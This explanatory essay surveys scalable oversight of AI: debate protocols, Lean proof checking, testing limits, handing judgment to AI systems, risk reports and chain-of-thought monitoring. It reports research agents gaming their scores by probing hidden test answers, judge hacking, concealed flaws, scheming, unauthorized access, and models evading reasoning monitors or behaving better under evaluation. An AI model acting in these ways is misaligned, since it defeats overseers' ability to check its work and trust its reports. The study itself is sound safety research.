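If the argument has d layers, Bob catches a lie in a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three layers of 99 claims each and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, while checking everything would mean checking 970,299 claims. Repeating the debate makes Bob very likely to catch the lie. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average.

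Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments if it can only ask for those judgments and has no access to how people arrive at them. This count includes judgments the honest debater has to look up or predict. In the sum, ρ is 2 in each of the ten rounds, and 2^10 is 1,024, so no such protocol can do much better than checking the whole list.

This matters for sign-offs on code, because a single hidden flaw can defeat the argument that the code is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could make the argument more stable by supplying so many tests that doubt about any one of them doesn't matter. That helps with ordinary bugs, which tend to show up in more than one test, but it helps less with a single flaw that an author has placed where no test reaches. They also suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that have to be exact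 and debate for those that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

Robustness matters even without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They prove that a single untrusted AI system can convince a judge if the result would stay the same after a small share of the human judgments changed. They suggest getting this robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also does without a truthful debater. It lets the checker return a single AI system to an earlier point in their exchange, and notes that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any AI model.

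### How little the judge has to read

A judge who can settle a question in principle may not have time to do so. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. In the sum, there are 1,024 numbers and 1,023 additions, so Alice's record has 2,047 entries. Eleven bits are enough to point to any one of them. The judge reads Bob's eleven bits, goes to that entry and checks only that one. For a calculation made up of s simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most

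log₂(s) + 3

bits, where the last three are the result of the disputed operation and its two inputs. A calculation with a trillion operations would take 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that it can't grow more slowly if the answer depends on every part of the question. For a question a million bits long, they put the number at around 20.

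These results again assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the numbers stay this low for debaters with realistic limits, or for a judge whose workings the debaters can't inspect. Counting bits also assumes that every bit is equally easy to read and judge. That is reasonable for the sum, but the last step of a debate about a research plan might be a single yes-or-no question that takes an expert a week to answer.

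### A safety case built on debate

Developers who wanted to rely on debate would need to show that all the parts work together. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman system for its own AI research. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to show that four conditions hold:

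1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies. This requires evidence that they haven't deliberately avoided strategies that would have earned high rewards.
2. When both debaters play close to their best, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. This requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't pay, and human judgments that reliably reward correct answers.
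3. Training continues while the system is in use, and this keeps the share of mistakes below a set limit.
4. At that rate of mistakes, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

Researchers don't yet know how to get the evidence for the first condition. To meet the second, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, including its requirement that arguments be stable. They plan to meet the fourth by restricting what the system can do. One copy of the system answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

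The fourth condition matters because debate training limits how often the system makes mistakes, but not how bad a single mistake can be. People who hold the ceiling view worry about a single catastrophic failure that goes unseen. Buhl and colleagues avoid that problem by choosing a setting where a few mistakes do little damage, and they treat higher-stakes uses as a further problem. They don't think anyone could make a strong case along these lines yet, but they hope better techniques will change that.

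### What debate asks of people

The safety case requires people to answer only the small questions at the end of debates correctly, or at least often enough that honesty remains the winning strategy, so no one has to understand the research as a whole. In practice, a model trained to predict human answers would probably judge most of the debates, so any systematic mistakes people make would carry over to it.

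None of the theorems shows that people can do this. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. The proofs show that a few such judgments can stand in for a very large number. If people would get the answer wrong even after judging every step, debate will reach the same wrong answer with fewer judgments.

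Having several judges vote limits the damage from random mistakes, but mistakes that all judges share are much worse. Suppose that everyone who reads the list of 1,024 numbers mistakes the digit 7 for a 1. Alice can say that an entry of 17 is 11, and give a total that is too low by 6. Even if Bob correctly names the false half in all ten rounds, the judge will read the 17 as 11 and declare Alice the winner. The judge might misread only a few entries on the list, but Alice needs only one of them. A debater that learns to steer toward such errors is judge hacking.

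The small questions may also be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Current protocols assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. On hard research tasks, some of these questions will probably remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Breaking up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but no one knows how often that is true of alignment research.

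In 2018, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether one statement follows from three others that they both accept. A judge with some training in logic might see that it does without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand. They thought that above some level of judging skill, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and that only experiments could show whether people reach that level. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges did become more accurate after debates, but the questions were about known scientific and technological discoveries,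 and the experimenters had the answers.

Some knowledge may be impossible to break down into small questions. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model works out step by step from what it learns by finding patterns in data, and debate is designed to check the first kind. After seeing hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, but be unable to give a chain of reasons. An AI system trained on far more examples than any person could study may learn a great deal this way. If it detects that a plan is dangerous but can't give reasons a person could check, it may lose the debate to an opponent with a plausible argument that the plan is safe.

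## The view that results can be checked without being understood

Even in the best debate, a person has to judge the last disputed point. Some researchers prefer checks that give the right result whether or not anyone understands the work. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that a verifier should check the answer and a human should check the question.

Miranda was answering colleagues who had noticed students growing confident of AI-assisted results they couldn't explain. Miranda's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement fits on one line, but most people could never check the proof. If an AI system writes the proof in a language that a computer can check, a person only has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. On this view, people still have to understand the statement, its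 definitions and its assumptions, which together are much shorter than the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a program that produces something of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean accepts a use of that function only if the input is a proof of A, so a mistake in the reasoning causes the same kind of error as passing text to a function that needs a number.

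In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every step of a proof. As LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains, the tools that produced the proof can be full of bugs, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs wherever they come from. People can therefore accept an AI system's proof without trusting the system, as long as they trust the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in that release, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. For more assurance, people can run a proof through kernels that other programmers have written.

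The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains why mathematicians want formal proofs. None of them can verify every result they build on, so they have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it was published. Writing a formal proof used to take specialist skill, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

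### Getting the statement right

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

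That mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the claim that every prime above 2 is odd, and gives a theorem that seems to express it:

if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd.

Lean accepts a proof of this. Since 4 isn't prime, no number meets both conditions, and the theorem tells us nothing about any prime.

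An expert can spot this in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. That is reasonable if errors are accidental, since a randomly garbled definition would probably make the classification false and so unprovable. The proof is much weaker evidence if whoever produced it also chose the definitions and wanted the theorem to be easy.

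*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, recommends extra precautions when a proof's author may be trying to mislead. One is Comparator, a tool that works with two files. A person writes the theorem statement in one, leaving the proof blank, and the AI system supplies its proof in the other. Comparator then checks that the proof is of that statement and uses only the axioms the person has allowed. The AI system can't pass the check by changing the theorem, but the person can still state the wrong theorem.

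In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the goal of formalizing all of mathematics but alarmed by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than to just waste resources.

### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two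 depended on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but in a formal proof it would normally make a step fail. However, Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code covered more, but someone who approved the paper because it came with Lean code would have relied on a check of a different result.

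The same caution applies to the six papers OpenAI released in December on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. One exception would disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also claim infinitely many exceptions, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that this goes beyond what Lean checked.

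Some results are so easy to check that they don't need Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture said that if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample, which Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out in full. It turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

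(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the three numbers are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Two inputs give the same output, so the map can't be reversed and the conjecture is false. A student who knows some calculus can confirm this in an afternoon.

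Finding the map was harder than checking it. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao says the cancellation looks like a "massive miracle" and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

The calculation shows that the conjecture is false but not why. Mathematicians later explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote that explanation to rely on as few apparent coincidences as possible, which he calls digestion. Digestion matters for further work because the conjecture is still open for maps of two variables, and a reader who has only checked the arithmetic cannot tell whether a similar trick could work there. Digestion is sometimes incomplete, as in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026),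 which Tao published about two weeks later about another conjecture that had turned out to be false.

In mathematics, people can accept a result first and understand it later. The delay is safe because a theorem has no effects beyond what it states, whereas a program that passes every check still does things that nobody checked.

### Tests and proofs for software

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so people check it by testing. When Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Bun's code in 11 days, Sumner, the only engineer supervising, relied largely on Bun's existing test suite to check the work.

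Tests only cover the inputs that someone chose to try. If a bug affects a share p of all inputs, then n random tests will all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 10,000 random tests will miss it less than once in 20,000 attempts. But if it affects one input in a billion, even a million tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. Accidental bugs often affect enough inputs for testing to find them, but someone who hides a bug on purpose can make it as rare as they like, for example by having it appear only when the input contains a particular password.

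Real tests have the same weakness, even though they aren't random. The port passed all of Bun's tests even though Claude had cut the number of file names Bun could store by 97%, so evidently no test needed more than the new limit. Tests also can't catch problems they don't measure, such as code that programmers won't be able to maintain in five years.

A proof can cover every input. In *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used data-compression program, from C into Lean. The translation passed its test suite, and the AI system then proved it correct. The theorem, given formally in *Lean* (2026), is that for any data and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original, provided the decompressor is allowed to produce that much output.

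No number of tests could establish this. But the theorem doesn't require compressed files to be smaller or to open in other programs, and users need both. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A reviewer could notice the omission without reading the code, but would have to know what compression is for.

### Questioning an AI system

Many claims have neither a formal proof nor a test suite, but a person may still be able to check parts of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out how much confidence such checks can justify. In each round, the person picks something to check, the AI system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes. The person never looks inside the AI system, which may be dishonest and far more capable than they are.

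The calculation uses two error bounds. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly. The person may also make mistakes, so let c be the lowest probability that they carry out the check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only when the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, so it survives a round with probability at most

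1 − c(1 − q).

Over n rounds these probabilities multiply, and the chance of accepting a false claim is at most

(1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ.

A true claim can fail too, if the AI system answers badly or the person slips. If a is the lowest probability of an adequate answer, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least

(a · c)ⁿ.

Both numbers fall with every extra round. More questions give better protection against false claims but also cause more true ones to be rejected.

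Suppose an AI system says that it has multiplied two large square tables of numbers, A and B, and that the answer is C. The person flips a coin for each column to get a random list t of 0s and 1s, and then compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is right, they always match. If any entry of C is wrong, they differ for at least half of all possible lists, so q is 1/2. Let a and c both be 0.99. After five rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong table is at most

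(1 − 0.99 × 0.5)⁵ = 0.505⁵ ≈ 3.3%,

and the chance of accepting a correct one is at least

(0.99 × 0.99)⁵ ≈ 90.4%.

With four rounds, the first figure would be 6.5%. With six, the second would drop to 88.6%. Keeping the first at or below 5% and the second at or above 90% therefore requires exactly five rounds. If the tables have 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with about two billion to redo the work.

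This works so well because a single wrong entry affects half of all possible checks. In most work, an error affects far fewer. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and a person checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the person carries out checks correctly 90% of the time, they need 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, and by then they would almost certainly have rejected a good one by mistake. Checking all 100 requirements in turn would be quicker. A large program with one hidden flaw is more like the schedule than the multiplication.

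No one has measured these probabilities for people, and the 99% figures above are only illustrative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which one language model questioned another, choosing its own questions instead of using checks with known error rates. In one test on difficult science questions, the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 94% of them. Haiku still rejected 91% when the experimenters also told Sonnet that the questioner was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defense. When Sonnet was instead trying to answer the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's acceptance there was no sign that an answer was right.

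### When no one can write the statement

The main objection is that the claims people most want to check, such as "this plan is safe" or "this policy is good", have no agreed formal statement. To state in Lean that a plan is safe, someone would have to define harm, decide how much risk is acceptable, and describe how people and other AI systems will respond. A valid proof would then show that the plan is safe under those assumptions. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* says that meaning can get lost between what people want and what they say, between what they say and what someone else writes in Lean, and between what they want and what they would want if they knew better.

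Miranda replies that far more can be put into mathematics than people assume, even love. Choosing what to ask is the part of the work that should stay with people, and it may be impossible to hand over. Miranda also accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

This reply works when people know what they want and only lack a way to check that they have got it, but it is less convincing for safety. To write a definition of "safe" that a superhuman planner couldn't satisfy with a dangerous plan, people would have to anticipate the ways such plans can go wrong, and according to the ceiling view, they can't do this. People can check a formal proof without understanding the argument, but they may need just as much understanding to write the statement to be proved.

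People can still prove narrower properties that make particular dangers less likely. Amazon's cloud computing division, for example, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. An overseer could ask for a proof that an AI agent's requests can never get past such rules, and wouldn't need to define safety in general to do so. Such a proof would suit a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues outline, which depends partly on restricting what the AI system can do.

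Oversight tasks differ in how much of the work a check can take over:

| Task | What a check can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Translating a program | Whether it behaves like the old one, on the tested inputs or on all of them | Whether the tests or theorems cover what users need |
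| Restricting an AI agent's access | Whether any request can break the rules | Whether the rules forbid enough |
| Reporting an experiment | Whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers | Whether the experiment supports the conclusion |
| Planning the release of an AI system | Whether the calculations in the plan are right | Whether the release is safe |

Alignment research includes tasks of every kind in this table, but its hardest questions are mostly like the last two. Strategic deception, one of the properties Wentworth thinks people can't easily verify, has no agreed formal definition. Lean could check a proof that a model never produces a certain output, but someone would first have to know which outputs are deceptive.

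## The view that people can hand the judging to AI systems

Some researchers think AI systems could do most of the judging of work that no test or proof can settle, because people mainly lack time. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that time is the main shortage in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand after a long enough investigation. Discussions of the problem usually imagine instead an AI whose actions have properties that no person could understand.

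The limit is then how much human time is available for each action. Suppose reviewers have 2,000 hours for 10,000 code changes, and finding a well-hidden flaw takes five hours. If they divide their time evenly, they get 12 minutes per change and find no such flaws. If they pick changes at random and spend five hours on each, they review 400, or 4%. An assistant that cuts the work to half an hour per change raises this to 40%, even though the reviewers could have understood all of those changes without it.

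Shlegeris accepts that some actions are so subtle that understanding one would cost more than the whole project, in which case it doesn't matter whether people call the action incomprehensible or just too expensive to understand. But much of the risk may come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that people couldn't expose by spending the project's entire budget. Judgments can also arrive too late, for example when an AI agent has to wait for approval before it does something risky. An AI judge could reduce both the cost and the delay, since it is cheap and fast.

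Anthropic has already used Claude to do such judging. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without permission. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is limited evidence that the search missed nothing, since a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

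### From help to deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Redwood Research published in February 2026, considers handing over much more. In what it calls full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern Earth, and the systems would accept correction from people. But if the systems turned out to be seeking power for themselves, people could no longer reliably stop them. In partial deference, people hand over some tasks and keep control of the rest.

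Redwood Research warns that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time for safety work. If developers can't get that time, it thinks deferring is probably their best option.

The first AI delegate wouldn't have to be perfect if it made its successors more trustworthy than itself. Redwood Research calls AI systems that are good enough to start this process members of a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of building a dangerously misaligned successor. The chance that 20 generations in a row avoid this is

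0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

But if each generation halves the risk for the next, the total risk stays below

2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 4%,

however many generations follow. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the start is good, it tentatively gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside dangers.

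It advises developers to hand over to the weakest AI system that can do the job, probably one about as capable as top human experts. Such a system is less likely to be scheming than a smarter one and is easier for people to oversee. Waiting for a smarter system wouldn't save much time. A year of research takes 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, but in both cases people would need at least a few months to make the handover safe.

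### Whether the delegate deserves trust

People who hand the judging to an AI system have to judge that system instead of each piece of work. They need to know that it isn't scheming. They also need to know that it does good work on tasks nobody can check, because an honest system could still be overconfident or choose a bad strategy. Possible evidence includes its record on tasks people can check, evaluations designed to reveal misalignment, and the reasoning it writes down while it works.

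Even a perfect record supports only a limited conclusion. If people check 1,000 tasks at random and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, since

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Over a million decisions, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 serious failures. That figure holds only if the delegate does as well on tasks people can't check as on tasks they can. It may do worse on harder tasks, and a scheming system would have a reason to behave well wherever it expected a check.

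### Claude as an alignment researcher

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 provides a record of this kind for alignment research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for an AI system that surpasses them. Both were small open models, and their main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered,

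PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's performance, S is the strong model's performance under weak supervision, and C is its performance after training on correct answers. If W is 60%, C is 80% and a method brings the strong model to 70%, its PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found, and they recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, far more than the two researchers, but this cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, which developers can afford.

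People still chose the problem, designed the scoring and had the correct answers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on math tasks and 47% on coding tasks. Their second-best method worked on math but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one simple version, so a better attempt might succeed, but success on small models did not reliably predict success on a large one.

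The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but someone who had looked only at the scores would have mistaken them for good research.

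Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. They also say understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Shlegeris's picture for now, but Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only results.

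In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of alignment benchmarks. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Handing the judging to AI systems would depend on weaker systems aligning stronger ones in this way. But people had designed the benchmarks, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

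### What evaluations can establish

Anthropic makes its case for trusting its models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior would very likely have been noticed, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can't settle much if the doubt is about Claude's honesty.

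METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

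Their reason for agreeing is a poor basis for deferring to a model's judgment. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe may be safe to use whatever its intentions, but people would hand the judging to a model because it was very capable.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, and outsiders, who can't see it, have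 to trust METR's judgment.

More access wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Redwood Research expects tests of behavior to give developers useful evidence but not high assurance. After a handover, thousands of copies of an AI system might work for months on questions whose answers nobody can check, and developers can't run a trial of this beforehand.

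### Reading the delegate's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an imperfect but unique opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave. Monitoring the reasoning works best if developers reward a model only for its results, because training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* explains why this was reassuring.

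By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was less confident. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer leave the reasoning entirely alone. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki hopes that developers can reverse some of this, for example by training monitors that also read a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

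This decline weakens the other evidence too. In the later Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the research agents and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tended to appear in its reasoning. If future agents cheat without writing it down, people will have less reason to believe that a good score reflects good research.

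### Judging the judge

Judging one AI delegate is in some ways easier than judging a million pieces of work, because experts can spend months on it. They can also copy the system, put it in thousands of staged situations and rerun a situation with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human employee.

Delegation saves the most human effort in the case Shlegeris describes, where people could understand any single action given enough time. They can then investigate a random sample in full and estimate how often the delegate approves bad work, without having to understand the rest. Sampling won't catch every rare failure, so it suits work where one mistake does limited damage.

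The question is harder when there is some work that no one can check. An honest delegate could then have the same record as one that only tells people what they would conclude themselves, as with the two reporters in the vault example. Choosing the wrong delegate would also affect every decision it makes, whereas mistakenly approving one piece of work may affect only that piece.

The advice to start with the weakest system that can do the job makes the question easier, because people can still check much of what that system does. But the system could still be scheming, a problem Redwood Research mostly assumes developers will deal with separately. The evidence from 2026 shows that Claude can do research much more clearly than it shows what Claude would do if no one could check.

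Companies have so far handed over much of the work but not the final decisions. OpenAI says people still decide which results to pursue and whether to release a system (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

People would have to approve full deference to AI systems before it began, and they might have to decide in a hurry. Redwood Research expects that rushed developers wouldn't be confident that they had met any particular standard. They would hand over when their best guess was that the alternatives were worse, and as time ran out, they might do this while it was still extremely risky.

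## The view that work should stop when people no longer understand it

Redwood Research thinks that developers who run out of time should probably defer to AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues instead want developers to commit in advance to stopping any work that the people responsible for it can't explain. They cite a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, which said that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. They argue that such approval is meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work.

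Proponents of this view expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding the result. Mistakes in this kind of work are hard to correct, because a flaw in training code can carry over into the trained model, where developers may not be able to detect it, and removing it means training again.

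### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

A rule for stopping work needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, leaves this vague. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and define it as the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must retain, while working with AI, to oversee the work meaningfully, keep their autonomy and be accountable for decisions. A person meets the threshold only if they can find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help.

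The threshold is lower than the skill needed to do the work unaided. A software developer must be able to reason about a program's assumptions and how it could fail, but doesn't have to memorize the language's syntax. A doctor must be able to list possible diagnoses and notice when the evidence contradicts one, but doesn't have to diagnose patients without AI.

AI help can hide a person's loss of understanding until something goes wrong. Lin and colleagues propose short, periodic checks without AI help. A developer might have to diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that keeping a human in the loop is a solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

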